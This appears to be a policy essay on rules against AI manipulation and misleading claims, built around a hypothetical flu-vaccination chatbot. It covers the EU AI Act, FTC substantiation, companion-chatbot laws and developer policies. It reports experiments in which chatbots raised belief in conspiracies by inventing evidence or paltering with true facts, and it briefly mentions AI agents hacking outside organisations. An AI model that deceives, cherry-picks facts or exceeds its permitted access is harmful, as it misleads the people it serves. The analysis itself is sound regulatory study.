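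The smoking example is hard to reconcile with the account of lawful persuasion. The European Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, but it uses a subliminal technique, which is hidden by definition. The chatbot is allowed because it benefits people. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban requires outcome harm, so process harm alone does not breach it. This gives a flu service much of the good-cause exemption that the previous section questioned. Vaccination is usually good for the person, so most manipulation that leads to it would be legal under Article 5.

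### Exploited vulnerability

Point (b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires material distortion and likely significant harm. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the law treats people in these groups as already less able to protect themselves. The European Commission also recommends more caution about harm to these groups when the evidence is uncertain.

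The three grounds leave out many vulnerabilities. Poverty and migration status can count as a specific situation, but loneliness cannot, because anybody may experience it. The frightened man's bereavement would presumably not count for the same reason, although exploiting it could still come under point (a). His age might bring him under point (b), but the European Commission sets no age at which a person becomes "older", although it uses a fixed limit of 18 for children. It is concerned that some older people have reduced mental capacity or struggle with complex technology.

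Contacting people because they are old is not in itself exploitation. Flu programmes do it for good medical reasons, and the European Commission lists systems that improve older people's health among those it does not intend the rules to cover.

### Flu messages inside and outside the ban

The table applies the guidance to invented cases. No authority has ruled on similar ones, so the last column is an interpretation of the guidance, not settled law.

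| What the assistant does | Technique | Significant harm likely? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the evidence that the vaccine lowers the risk of serious illness, with a link to the booking page | None | No | Outside, as lawful persuasion |
| Sends the guilt message to a healthy daughter | Manipulative | No | Outside |
| Tells a healthy adult "Have the vaccine and you will not get flu" | Deceptive | Usually not | Outside |
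| Makes the same promise to a transplant patient, who then stops avoiding people with flu | Deceptive | Yes | Inside, if the service could have foreseen it |
| Tells someone whose last flu vaccination nearly killed her that the reaction was "nothing to worry about" | Deceptive | Yes | Inside |
| Describes deaths from flu every night to a woman who has mentioned her panic attacks | Manipulative | Possibly, to her mental health | Uncertain |
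| Sells a costly "immunity package" to a man whose memory is failing | Exploits age or disability | Yes, if he loses a lot of money | Inside point (b) |

The same words can be legal in one conversation and illegal in another, as with the promise of complete protection. To apply Article 5, a judge model would need not only the message but also some information about the recipient's health and what the recipient was likely to do next.

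Other European laws may cover manipulation that Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit. The European Commission points out that consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive business practices whether or not they cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that EU data protection law requires personal data to be treated fairly, which regulators take to rule out manipulative design. It also notes that online platforms have a separate duty not to deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces. Consumer law may not apply to a public body that sells nothing, but data protection law still covers the patient data it holds. Using a daughter's remark about her father to make her feel guilty might therefore be a data protection problem even if it did not breach the AI Act.

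### When the ban applies, and to whom

Article 5 binds both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Putting a prohibited system on the market is a breach even if no one has been hurt yet, because the harm only has to be likely. The European Commission also expects companies that supply general-purpose models to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid manipulation in their terms of use.

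Inside Privacy explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and that the Commission accepts that developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. The flu service could therefore train its assistant to shift simulated patients' beliefs without breaking Article 5's ban, however manipulative the assistant became. The exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, such as an automated trial of different messages on actual patients.

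Breaching the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. These are the Act's highest fines, and the European Commission cites them as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, so a private clinic could face a very large fine for a message that a public flu service could send without being fined.

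### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left points (a) and (b) unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes later deadlines for high-risk systems as the most significant change for most businesses. The amendments also banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December with the same maximum fines.

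The European Union's new ban is more concrete than the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). A provider breaks the new ban if the system's purpose is to create the images, or if its design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and there are no adequate safeguards. Unlike under Article 5(1)(a), nobody has to prove significant harm or show what a victim would otherwise have decided. A tester can check most of the new ban's conditions before release by trying to produce the images. A ban on manipulation could follow the same pattern and depend, for example, on whether testers can repeatedly get an assistant to threaten people or invent medical facts.

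The amendments also changed who enforces the rules. National authorities normally enforce them and take complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. With some exceptions, the European Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would generally supervise a chatbot that a model company offers to the public, while the national authority would still supervise a flu assistant that a health service built on somebody else's model.

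For systems within its remit, the AI Office can demand access, inspect premises and order a company to keep its records. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. If the company resists, European Union law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers would be useful for finding hidden goals in a system's instructions or reward.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that separate powers over the underlying models took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

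The bans on manipulation and exploitation remain largely untested. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. If that was the Act's first real test, nobody had tested the manipulation ban in the 20 months since it took effect. Until a court or an authority decides a case, operators have little besides the Commission's examples for judging how much distortion is "appreciable" and how much harm is "significant".

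### Evidence before the claim: US advertising law

The United States has no general federal ban on AI manipulation, but its old and much-used rule against deceptive advertising makes no exception for software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, set out the test in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to show that the advertiser intended to deceive. It also does not have to show significant harm, which makes the American rule stricter than Article 5 on this point.

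A second duty, *prior substantiation*, requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Suppose a US pharmacy chain's assistant tells customers that a vitamin tablet halves their risk of flu. If the chain has no evidence at the time, it has broken the rule, even if a good study supports the claim a month later.

How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. In a policy statement of 1984, the FTC listed the factors it considers:

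- the type of claim and the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of gathering evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, such as "two clinical trials show", the advertiser must have at least that much proof. For health claims, the US Federal Trade Commission asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which under its 2022 guidance generally means randomised controlled trials in people. The rule mostly doesn't cover boasts that are too vague to check.

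Prior substantiation is probably the most practical idea in existing law for anyone building a persuasive system, because it depends on what evidence the advertiser has on file rather than on what the customer was thinking. But the advertiser has to know the claim before publishing it. A chatbot, unlike a printed advertisement, may make a new claim in every conversation, so nobody can check the evidence beforehand. An operator could comply by giving the chatbot a list of approved claims with the evidence for each, and blocking any factual claim that is not on the list.

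The duty therefore applies before publication, but the agency usually enforces it afterwards. For a first offence, it often obtains an order to stop rather than a fine. The rule binds businesses but doesn't govern a public health service or a political campaign's arguments, so two of the main users of persuasive AI fall outside it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Some legislators have focused on chatbots that act as friends or partners, where the pressure comes from the relationship itself. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties, with a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. It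 also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

Neither law contains a general ban on manipulation. Both rely mainly on disclosure, which did not clearly reduce persuasion in the bookshop experiment. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, addresses emotional pressure more directly. Under its text, operators must prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as those that prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot.

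China's internet regulator proposed broader language in December 2025, in draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would forbid providers to harm users' mental health through emotional manipulation, or to use misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Users would get a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Unlike Article 5, the clause on unreasonable decisions has no explicit threshold of significant harm, but someone must judge which decisions are unreasonable, and a health official might include declining a flu vaccination.

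An assistant that only answers questions about flu and books appointments would probably fall outside all of these rules, because they cover companionship. That might change if the service gave it a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations, which designers may well want to do because people are more likely to reply when they feel rapport.

### Developers' own rules

A health service in any country will probably build on a large developer's model, so that developer's rules also apply. Some shape how the model behaves, some restrict what customers may do with it, and some set the conditions for releasing it.

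Anthropic uses its constitution (January 2026 version) to train its Claude models. The constitution says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that use Claude can restrict and adjust its behaviour, but they may not turn it against its users, for example by having it create "false urgency". The frightened man's story might pass as accurate, but the claim "two slots left today" would be false if there were forty.

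These limits aren't absolute. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of hard constraints for catastrophic matters such as biological weapons. Honesty is not on the list, although Anthropic says it is close to being a hard constraint. Training a model on the constitution makes honest persuasion more likely, but doesn't guarantee it or block any particular message.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bars them from steering users towards an agenda of their own. The 2025 versions allow political persuasion aimed at a general audience but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI's usage policies, which bind customers rather than the model, have prohibited use for "political campaigning" and lobbying since October 2025. A campaign might therefore get a persuasive speech from the model but break its contract by using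 it.

Another kind of limit is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model *could* do. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in 2023 to govern severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle it through the Model Spec, restrictions on political use and investigations of misuse. The revised framework no longer required the company to measure how persuasive a model was before releasing it.

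Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out when a model needs extra protection. The threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. One flu assistant is unlikely to come anywhere near that threshold. The framework is meant to catch models that could distort an election or a financial market, and it does not protect the daughter who receives one cruel text.

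### What each rule covers

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulation, deception or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | From market release; harm need only be likely |
| US advertising law | Misleading claims, and objective claims without evidence | Businesses | Duty before publication; enforcement usually after |
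| New York and California chatbot laws | Disclosure and protection for users at risk of suicide | Operators of companion chatbots | During use |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Emotional manipulation and traps | Providers of human-like chatbots | During design and use |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence by illegitimate means | Claude, and businesses that use it | In training and use |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and usage policies | Hidden agendas, targeted political manipulation, campaign use | The models and OpenAI's customers | In training and use |
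| Google DeepMind's threshold | Requires extra protection for a model capable of severe manipulation | Google DeepMind | Mainly before release |

None of these provisions sets a numerical limit on how many points a system may move someone's belief, how many messages it may send to a person who has not replied, or how many times it may ask again after a refusal. The only numbers in them are for fines and the hours between reminders. They also do not require operators to compare people's beliefs with the evidence before and after a conversation. The flu service's limit of three messages per winter would be chosen by the service, not required by any of these provisions.

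## Writing a rule against misleading claims

An approved list of claims, with the evidence for each, would stop the flu assistant from inventing facts. The assistant could still choose the two most alarming facts on the list and leave out the one that puts them in proportion. A rule that covers such a message has to require more than true sentences, and each extra requirement is harder to check.

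### Truth, completeness and overall accuracy

An operator could adopt any of three rules. *Claim accuracy* requires every claim to be true. *Completeness* also forbids withholding a relevant fact. *Overall accuracy*, the strictest, requires the message as a whole to give people an impression that fits the evidence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three ways of deceiving that roughly match these rules: fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which technically true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication.

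Professional fact-checkers already consider more than whether a claim is accurate. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reproduces the labels of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. "Half True" covers statements that leave out important details or take things out of context. "Mostly False" covers statements that contain some truth but leave out facts that would give a different impression.

| Rule | What a checker needs | What can still get through |
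|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | The transcript and a reliable source for each claim | True facts selected to mislead |
| Completeness | Also a list of all the relevant facts | All the facts, in slanted order or wording |
| Overall accuracy | Also what readers conclude, and what the evidence supports | Misleading messages that the readers' questions happen to miss |

Checking a conversation for accuracy means splitting it into separate claims and looking each one up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. One language model extracted the factual claims from each reply, ignoring opinions and advice. A further step discarded claims too vague to verify, and a model with live web access scored the rest from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Such scores can be unreliable because many statements are ambiguous,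 subjective or disputed among experts, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out. Checking the flu assistant is easier, since a judge model only has to match each sentence to a claim that the service's doctors have approved.

Checking whether a message is complete requires a list of everything the system could have said, which the recipient can't supply. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) notes that a receiver cannot verify whether a sender left data out, or even how much data the sender had. Somebody must also decide which facts are relevant. According to *Beware of deception* (2023), a half-truth intentionally omits details that "would significantly alter its meaning". *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) calls a fact material if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. This test suits a machine better because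 nobody has to establish an intention. It also lets the answer vary between people, which it should, because a warning about allergic reactions matters far more to someone who has had one.

A message's overall accuracy depends on the impression it leaves, so a checker has to ask readers. The flu service could ask people what they believe after reading a message and compare their answers with the evidence. It could also show reviewers the message and the complete evidence, and ask whether the message makes the vaccine look better than the evidence warrants.

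### Conspiracy theories with and without a truth instruction

The best evidence on how much the accuracy of claims matters comes from four experiments that Costello and colleagues ran with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. These people then exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again.

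In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In Study 3, the researchers withdrew that permission and told the chatbot that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Study | Chatbot | People | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
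| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | about 12 points | about 13 points |
| 3 | Ordinary GPT-4o with the truth instruction | 818 | 4.55 points | about 11 points |

Without the truth instruction, the chatbot raised belief in conspiracy theories when arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no significant difference. In Study 1, arguing against the conspiracy moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8% for arguing in favour. But people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and they found the chatbot more informative and less adversarial when it made them. User ratings, like complaints, are therefore a poor way to find misleading conversations.

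The truth instruction cut the rise in belief by more than half and left debunking almost as effective as before. It mostly reduced persuasion for the side with the weaker evidence, which is roughly what a good rule should do.

However, this result may overstate the effect of the truth instruction. Study 3 withdrew the permission to invent evidence as well as demanding the truth, and no group talked to a chatbot that had neither the permission nor the demand. A health service would never tell its assistant to invent evidence, so it might gain less from adding a truth instruction. The researchers also recruited the Study 3 participants separately, and these participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in Study 2. The steady effect of debunking suggests that they were not simply harder to persuade, but Costello and colleagues still label the Study 3 analyses exploratory.

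The new beliefs were also easy to reverse, at least immediately. After conversations in which the chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In Studies 1 and 2, belief ended up lower than at the start. The second chatbot had the whole transcript and the first one's instructions, but an operator that doesn't know its assistant has misled someone will not send a correction.

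### Changing sides and weaker arguments

The truth instruction reduced belief. In Study 3, the chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory in only 85.2% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of the others and found that the chatbot often supported the theory at first, then argued against it as it presented accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points, more than deliberate debunking usually achieved.

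If 14.8% of conversations moved belief by −14.4 points and the average over all of them was +4.55, the rest must have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average, compared with about 12 in Study 2. As a rough estimate, weaker arguments therefore account for about four points of the reduction, and the conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue its side account for a little over three.

The chatbot may have kept arguing mainly for theories with some merit, in which case 7.8 points overstates how effective honest advocacy would be for a typical conspiracy theory. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the conversations in which the chatbot did argue for the theory with debunking conversations in which it would have been equally willing to argue for the theory. Arguing for the theory was still about three points less effective than debunking it.

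Only the weaker arguments are likely to matter for the flu service, because the assistant promotes something well supported by evidence, and accurate facts will seldom lead it to argue the opposite. A model's reluctance to mislead is also a fragile protection, because training that rewards bookings could erode it or teach the model to fabricate.

Reluctance may also depend on whose model the operator uses. In Study 4, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4. All four were allowed to invent evidence and had no truth instruction, so the study tested the developers' default safeguards rather than a truth rule. Costello and colleagues scored outright refusals separately from replies that argued for the other side. This distinction is useful to operators because a refusal presumably leaves people's beliefs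 roughly unchanged, whereas the replies that argued for the other side in Study 3 changed them a lot. Google replaced its model with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study. An operator that depends on a supplier's safeguards would need to test them again after such a change.

### Paltering

Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose in Study 3, although the chatbot's claims were about as accurate when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one (averages of 90 and 91 out of 100). Belief rose by 8.2 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where the chatbot argued for a theory.

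Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The chatbot could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false one. For example, the American flag moved while astronauts were planting it on the Moon, and NASA later seems to have erased the original tapes of the first landing. Neither fact is a good reason to doubt the landing, but together they suggest that it was filmed on a set and covered up. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of paltering, and some of the rise may be due to the remaining inaccurate claims. But it does show that a chatbot can lead people away from the truth even when few of its claims are inaccurate.

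Paltering is usually defined as using true statements to create a false belief, a definition that comes from *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), a study of negotiators. In its example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. While discussing the offer, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, but they lead her to conclude that she would be easy to replace. If she had said "You must have many other qualified candidates" and the recruiter had kept quiet, that would have been a lie of omission, which is less active than paltering because the recruiter would have said nothing to create the false belief.

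Rogers and colleagues found that palterers defend themselves by pointing out that they told the truth, but the people they misled judge them about as harshly as liars once they find out. People were especially critical of paltering in answer to a direct question. Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper, has had her data in other studies come under suspicion. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect it for only one pilot study, and the fourth doesn't know. The main findings therefore probably don't depend on her data, and they should concern a service that will text the same adults again next winter.

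### Choosing among true facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, describes this kind of persuasion mathematically. A persuader has a set of true facts *F* and wants somebody to believe a claim *E*. The problem is to find a selection *R* from those facts that raises the listener's belief to some threshold *p*:

P(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*, where *R* ⊆ *F*.

Wojtowicz proves that finding a persuasive selection of facts is *NP-complete*. No known method does it quickly in every case, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Checking that a given selection persuades, however, is quick. He suggests that this difference is one reason people accept arguments they would never have thought of, and why persuasion has employed so many highly paid people.

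Cherry-picking is difficult when each fact changes the meaning of the others. If the facts bear on the claim independently, anyone can do it by keeping those that help, and the effect can be large.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so her odds are 1. Three facts are relevant. The strength of each is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Two facts favour the claim, with ratios of 2 each, and the third counts against it, with a ratio of 0.25. The listener updates her odds by multiplying them by the ratio of each fact she hears.

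- All three facts: 1 × 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1, so her belief stays at 50%.
- The two favourable facts: 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, so her belief rises to 4/5, or 80%.
- The unfavourable fact alone: 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so her belief falls to 20%.

Three true facts that should leave her undecided can therefore take her to 80% or to 20%, depending on who chooses which of them she sees. Her only mistake is not realising that someone has made a selection. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, call the result her *naive belief*, the one she would hold if she assumed that the sender had disclosed everything.

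A more suspicious listener could protect herself. If she knows that there are three facts and that the sender wants her to accept the claim, she can guess that the missing fact is unfavourable. Economists often assume that listeners think like this. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019), the receiver expects the sender to hide bad evidence and discounts the message accordingly. But this works only if the listener knows roughly how much evidence exists. Dai and colleagues show that senders can prove they have hidden nothing if the receiver knows how many experiments the senders could have run, because they can disclose that many results. People who text a chatbot usually don't know how much evidence exists.

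*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) analyses senders whose messages must contain the truth but not necessarily all of it, which is a mathematical version of claim accuracy. If the receiver has only a limited number of possible actions, the sender may not reveal everything, even to a suspicious receiver. For example, someone deciding about a flu vaccination can only book or not book.

This suggests an easy safeguard. The flu assistant could say "Here are two of the five things to know before you decide" and link to the full list. It would then be obvious that something was missing, although people would still have to care enough to read the rest.

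### All the facts with a slant

Requiring completeness would prevent the jump from 50% to 80%, because the assistant would have to mention the unfavourable fact. Giannouris and colleagues tested how much distortion is still possible when a language model is given all the facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare and finance, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Without being asked to mislead, twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment.

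The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in those written with a goal. About 93% of the summaries with a goal mentioned all six facts, so they would have passed a completeness check.

The order and wording of the facts changed much more. When the models had a goal, the share of comparisons in which favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones rose by about 11 percentage points. All twelve configurations also worded the facts in ways that favoured the institution. One health insurance plan had an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900. The summary meant to increase enrolment called this "just $8,900" and listed the lack of cover outside the plan's network under "Emergency safety net". Checking whether a fact appears won't catch wording that overstates a benefit without being false, so such wording needs its own rule.

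Two reviewers then compared 50 pairs of summaries with the complete evidence, without knowing which summary had a goal. For the 25 pairs with the most measured distortion, they picked the goal-driven summary as the one that created a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements. For the 25 with the least, they did so in only 14%. But in half of their judgements on these low-distortion pairs, they still picked the goal-driven summary as more likely to make someone act. This suggests that the flu service's messages could be more persuasive than neutral ones without giving a false impression.

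Giannouris and colleagues also tried adding an instruction not to omit, soften or amplify any fact. In the two small models they tested, it reduced the slant in wording by nearly two thirds but didn't remove it. An instruction like this takes almost no effort to add, so an operator might as well include it.

In their work, a small judge model matched a human check on 97.8% of decisions about whether a sentence mentioned a fact, and on 79% of decisions about whether the wording was slanted. A service with a list of facts can therefore enforce completeness with some confidence, but a judge model's rating of slant is better treated as a reason for a person to review the text.

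### A truth clause for the flu assistant

The flu service needs all three rules, because claim accuracy is the easiest to enforce and overall accuracy is its main goal. Its truth clause might read:

1. The assistant makes a factual claim about flu or the vaccine only if the claim is on the approved list.
2. Before someone books, the assistant tells them every fact that could plausibly change the decision of a person in their position. A fact that qualifies a claim goes in the same message as the claim.
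3. The assistant answers a direct question directly, or admits that it can't.
4. A message must not leave its readers much further from the evidence than the service's full account would.

The last item needs a number. The service could show a message to one group of people and the full account to another, and then ask both groups how many of 100 adults who would otherwise catch flu the vaccine would spare (40, in the earlier example). Let *M* be the average error of those who read the message and *F* the average error of those who read the full account. The message passes if *M* ≤ *F* + 5. (The five points and the figures below are illustrative.)

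The comparison with a full account matters because some people will get the answer wrong whatever they read, and the service shouldn't be held responsible for those errors. Averaging the errors rather than the answers prevents guesses that are too high from cancelling out guesses that are too low.

Now take a message that is true and misleading:

> "Flu put 1,200 people in this county in hospital last winter. Not one of the patients we vaccinated in our first week was among them."

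Both sentences are accurate. But the county has 600,000 people, so about one in 500 went to hospital, and the service vaccinated only 40 patients in its first week. If the vaccine did nothing, there would still be a 92% chance that none of the 40 went to hospital. If it halved the risk, the chance would be 96%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so the second sentence provides almost no evidence that the vaccine works, although it sounds decisive.

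The message passes item 1 if somebody has put both figures on the approved list, which could easily happen because both are correct. Item 2 ought to catch it, since the number 40 qualifies the claim. But a judge model working from a list of important facts would probably miss this, because nobody writing the list would have thought to include the number of patients in the first week. The assistant could add all the usual facts about side effects and still leave the false impression.

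The message fails item 4. Suppose people who read it think the vaccine would spare 90 of the 100, so their average error is 50 points. If the average error after reading the full account is 12, the limit is 17. An honest replacement, which would probably win fewer bookings, is "The vaccine spares about 40 of every 100 adults who would otherwise catch flu. You can book here."

Item 3 covers a different kind of paltering. Someone asks whether the vaccine has side effects, and the assistant replies that millions of people get the vaccine every year. The reply is true, but it implies that there are no side effects.

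The service can't test every reply on a group of readers, but it could test its standard messages before launch and a sample of real replies afterwards. For the rest, it could use the method of Giannouris and colleagues and have the same model write a second reply from the same facts without the aim of getting a booking. A person could then review any large differences between the two. The service would also need to ask its readers more than one question, because a message can be accurate about how well the vaccine works and still mislead people about its side effects or their own risk.

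### What a short message may leave out

One objection is that every short message omits something, so if leaving out a relevant fact is misleading, the assistant can say hardly anything. A text message of two or three sentences can't cover the evidence on flu vaccines, which fills books. Wojtowicz himself accepts that selection is normal where attention is limited, and gives the example of an employer who asks for no more than three letters of recommendation.

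The objection is valid against a rule that every message must mention every fact, but the clause doesn't require this. Item 2 applies to facts that could change the decision, and the assistant can give them at any point in the conversation before the booking. A first text that reads only "You can book your flu vaccination here" misleads few people, even though it omits nearly everything, because it makes no claim about how well the vaccine works.

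A short message also doesn't have to cherry-pick, because it can summarise the evidence instead of giving only part of it. In the example with three facts, any message that gave only one or two of them would move the listener away from 50%. "The evidence is evenly balanced" is shorter than any of those messages and leaves her at 50%, as all three facts would. "About 40 of every 100" summarises the evidence on the vaccine in the same way.

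The objection is stronger when a summary hides differences between people. "About 40 of every 100" may be right on average but wrong for a transplant patient, and the assistant might have to ask several questions to find the right figure. Some people will stop replying at each question, including a few who would have booked. The service could make no claims in its first text and ask about health conditions only when someone wants to know how well the vaccine works for them.

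## Writing a rule against exaggeration

The truth clause limits which claims the flu assistant may make, but a language model rarely repeats an approved claim word for word. If the service's doctors approve "the vaccine lowers your risk of flu", the assistant might write "the vaccine protects you from flu". A checker would find no new fact to look up, because the second wording only states the approved claim more strongly. A rule against exaggeration therefore has to compare the strength of a claim with the strength of the evidence for it.

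### Five forms of exaggeration

The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | What the evidence shows | What the message says |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation stated as cause | Vaccinated adults took fewer sick days, perhaps because healthier people get vaccinated | "The vaccine cuts your sick days" |
| Narrow result stated generally | The vaccine worked well in healthy adults under 50 in one winter | "The vaccine works well" |
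| Relative risk without the absolute one | The risk of flu fell from 2% to 1% | "Halves your risk" |
| Superlative | The vaccine works about as well as two others | "The most effective vaccine there is" |
| False scarcity | Forty appointments are free today | "Appointments are almost gone" |

False scarcity is the easiest to check, because the evidence is a number in the booking system. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of AI-written phone notifications, classes "Only 1 left!" as manipulation when there is plenty of stock. A true claim about scarcity can still mislead. "Two slots left today" is no reason to hurry if sixty are free tomorrow.

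### Half the risk or one percentage point

Suppose 2% of unvaccinated adults catch flu in a winter, compared with 1% of vaccinated adults, and the vaccine causes the whole difference (illustrative figures). Write *p*₀ for the risk without the vaccine and *p*₁ for the risk with it. There are two standard ways to describe the benefit:

- the relative reduction, (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀ = (2 − 1) / 2 = 50%
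- the absolute reduction, *p*₀ − *p*₁ = 1 percentage point.

If a vaccine cuts the risk of flu from 2% to 1%, it is correct to say either that it halves the risk or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point. Out of 100 people who have the vaccine, one avoids flu because of it. But "half the risk" would also describe a fall from 20% to 10%, which spares ten people in 100, or from 0.02% to 0.01%, which spares one in 10,000. Someone who doesn't know the starting risk can't tell these apart. The absolute figure can also mislead, because one percentage point sounds trivial, yet in a county of 600,000 people it would mean 6,000 fewer cases.

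Mixing relative and absolute risks is worse than using either alone. Say a vaccine cuts the risk of flu from 2% to 1% and raises the risk of fever from 1% to 2%. "It halves your risk of flu, and only one more person in 100 gets a fever" makes the benefit sound much larger than the harm, although both changes are one percentage point.

The honest replacement message in the previous section has a milder version of this fault. "The vaccine spares about 40 of every 100 adults who would otherwise catch flu" describes a relative reduction of 40%, but a hurried reader may think that 40 of every 100 vaccinated people benefit. If five in 100 unvaccinated adults catch flu (also an illustrative figure), the vaccine spares two in 100. A clearer message would be "Out of 100 adults, about five catch flu in a winter without the vaccine and three with it."

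### Claim and source on the same scale

Researchers worked out how to score exaggeration by studying university press releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers they described. For studies that had found only a correlation, they graded the main claim in each text on a seven-level scale. The levels are theirs, but the flu examples are invented:

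1. No statement about a relationship
2. A statement that there is no relationship
3. Correlation: "Vaccinated people go into hospital less often"
4. Ambiguous: "Vaccination is linked to fewer hospital stays"
5. Conditional cause: "Vaccination might keep people out of hospital"
6. Possible cause: "Vaccination can keep people out of hospital"
7. Cause: "Vaccination keeps people out of hospital"

A press release exaggerates if its claim is at a higher level on the scale than the paper's claim. The scale is ordinal, which means the levels have an order but the distances between them have no meaning. A checker can therefore say that a message exaggerates, but not that it exaggerates twice as much as another.

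On this measure, 33% of the press releases exaggerated. Using similar scales for other kinds of claim, Sumner and colleagues found that 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did, and that 36% of those about animal or laboratory studies overstated what the results meant for people. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported fewer exaggerated causal claims after Sumner's study. Publishing the scores may have helped, though other things could also have changed.

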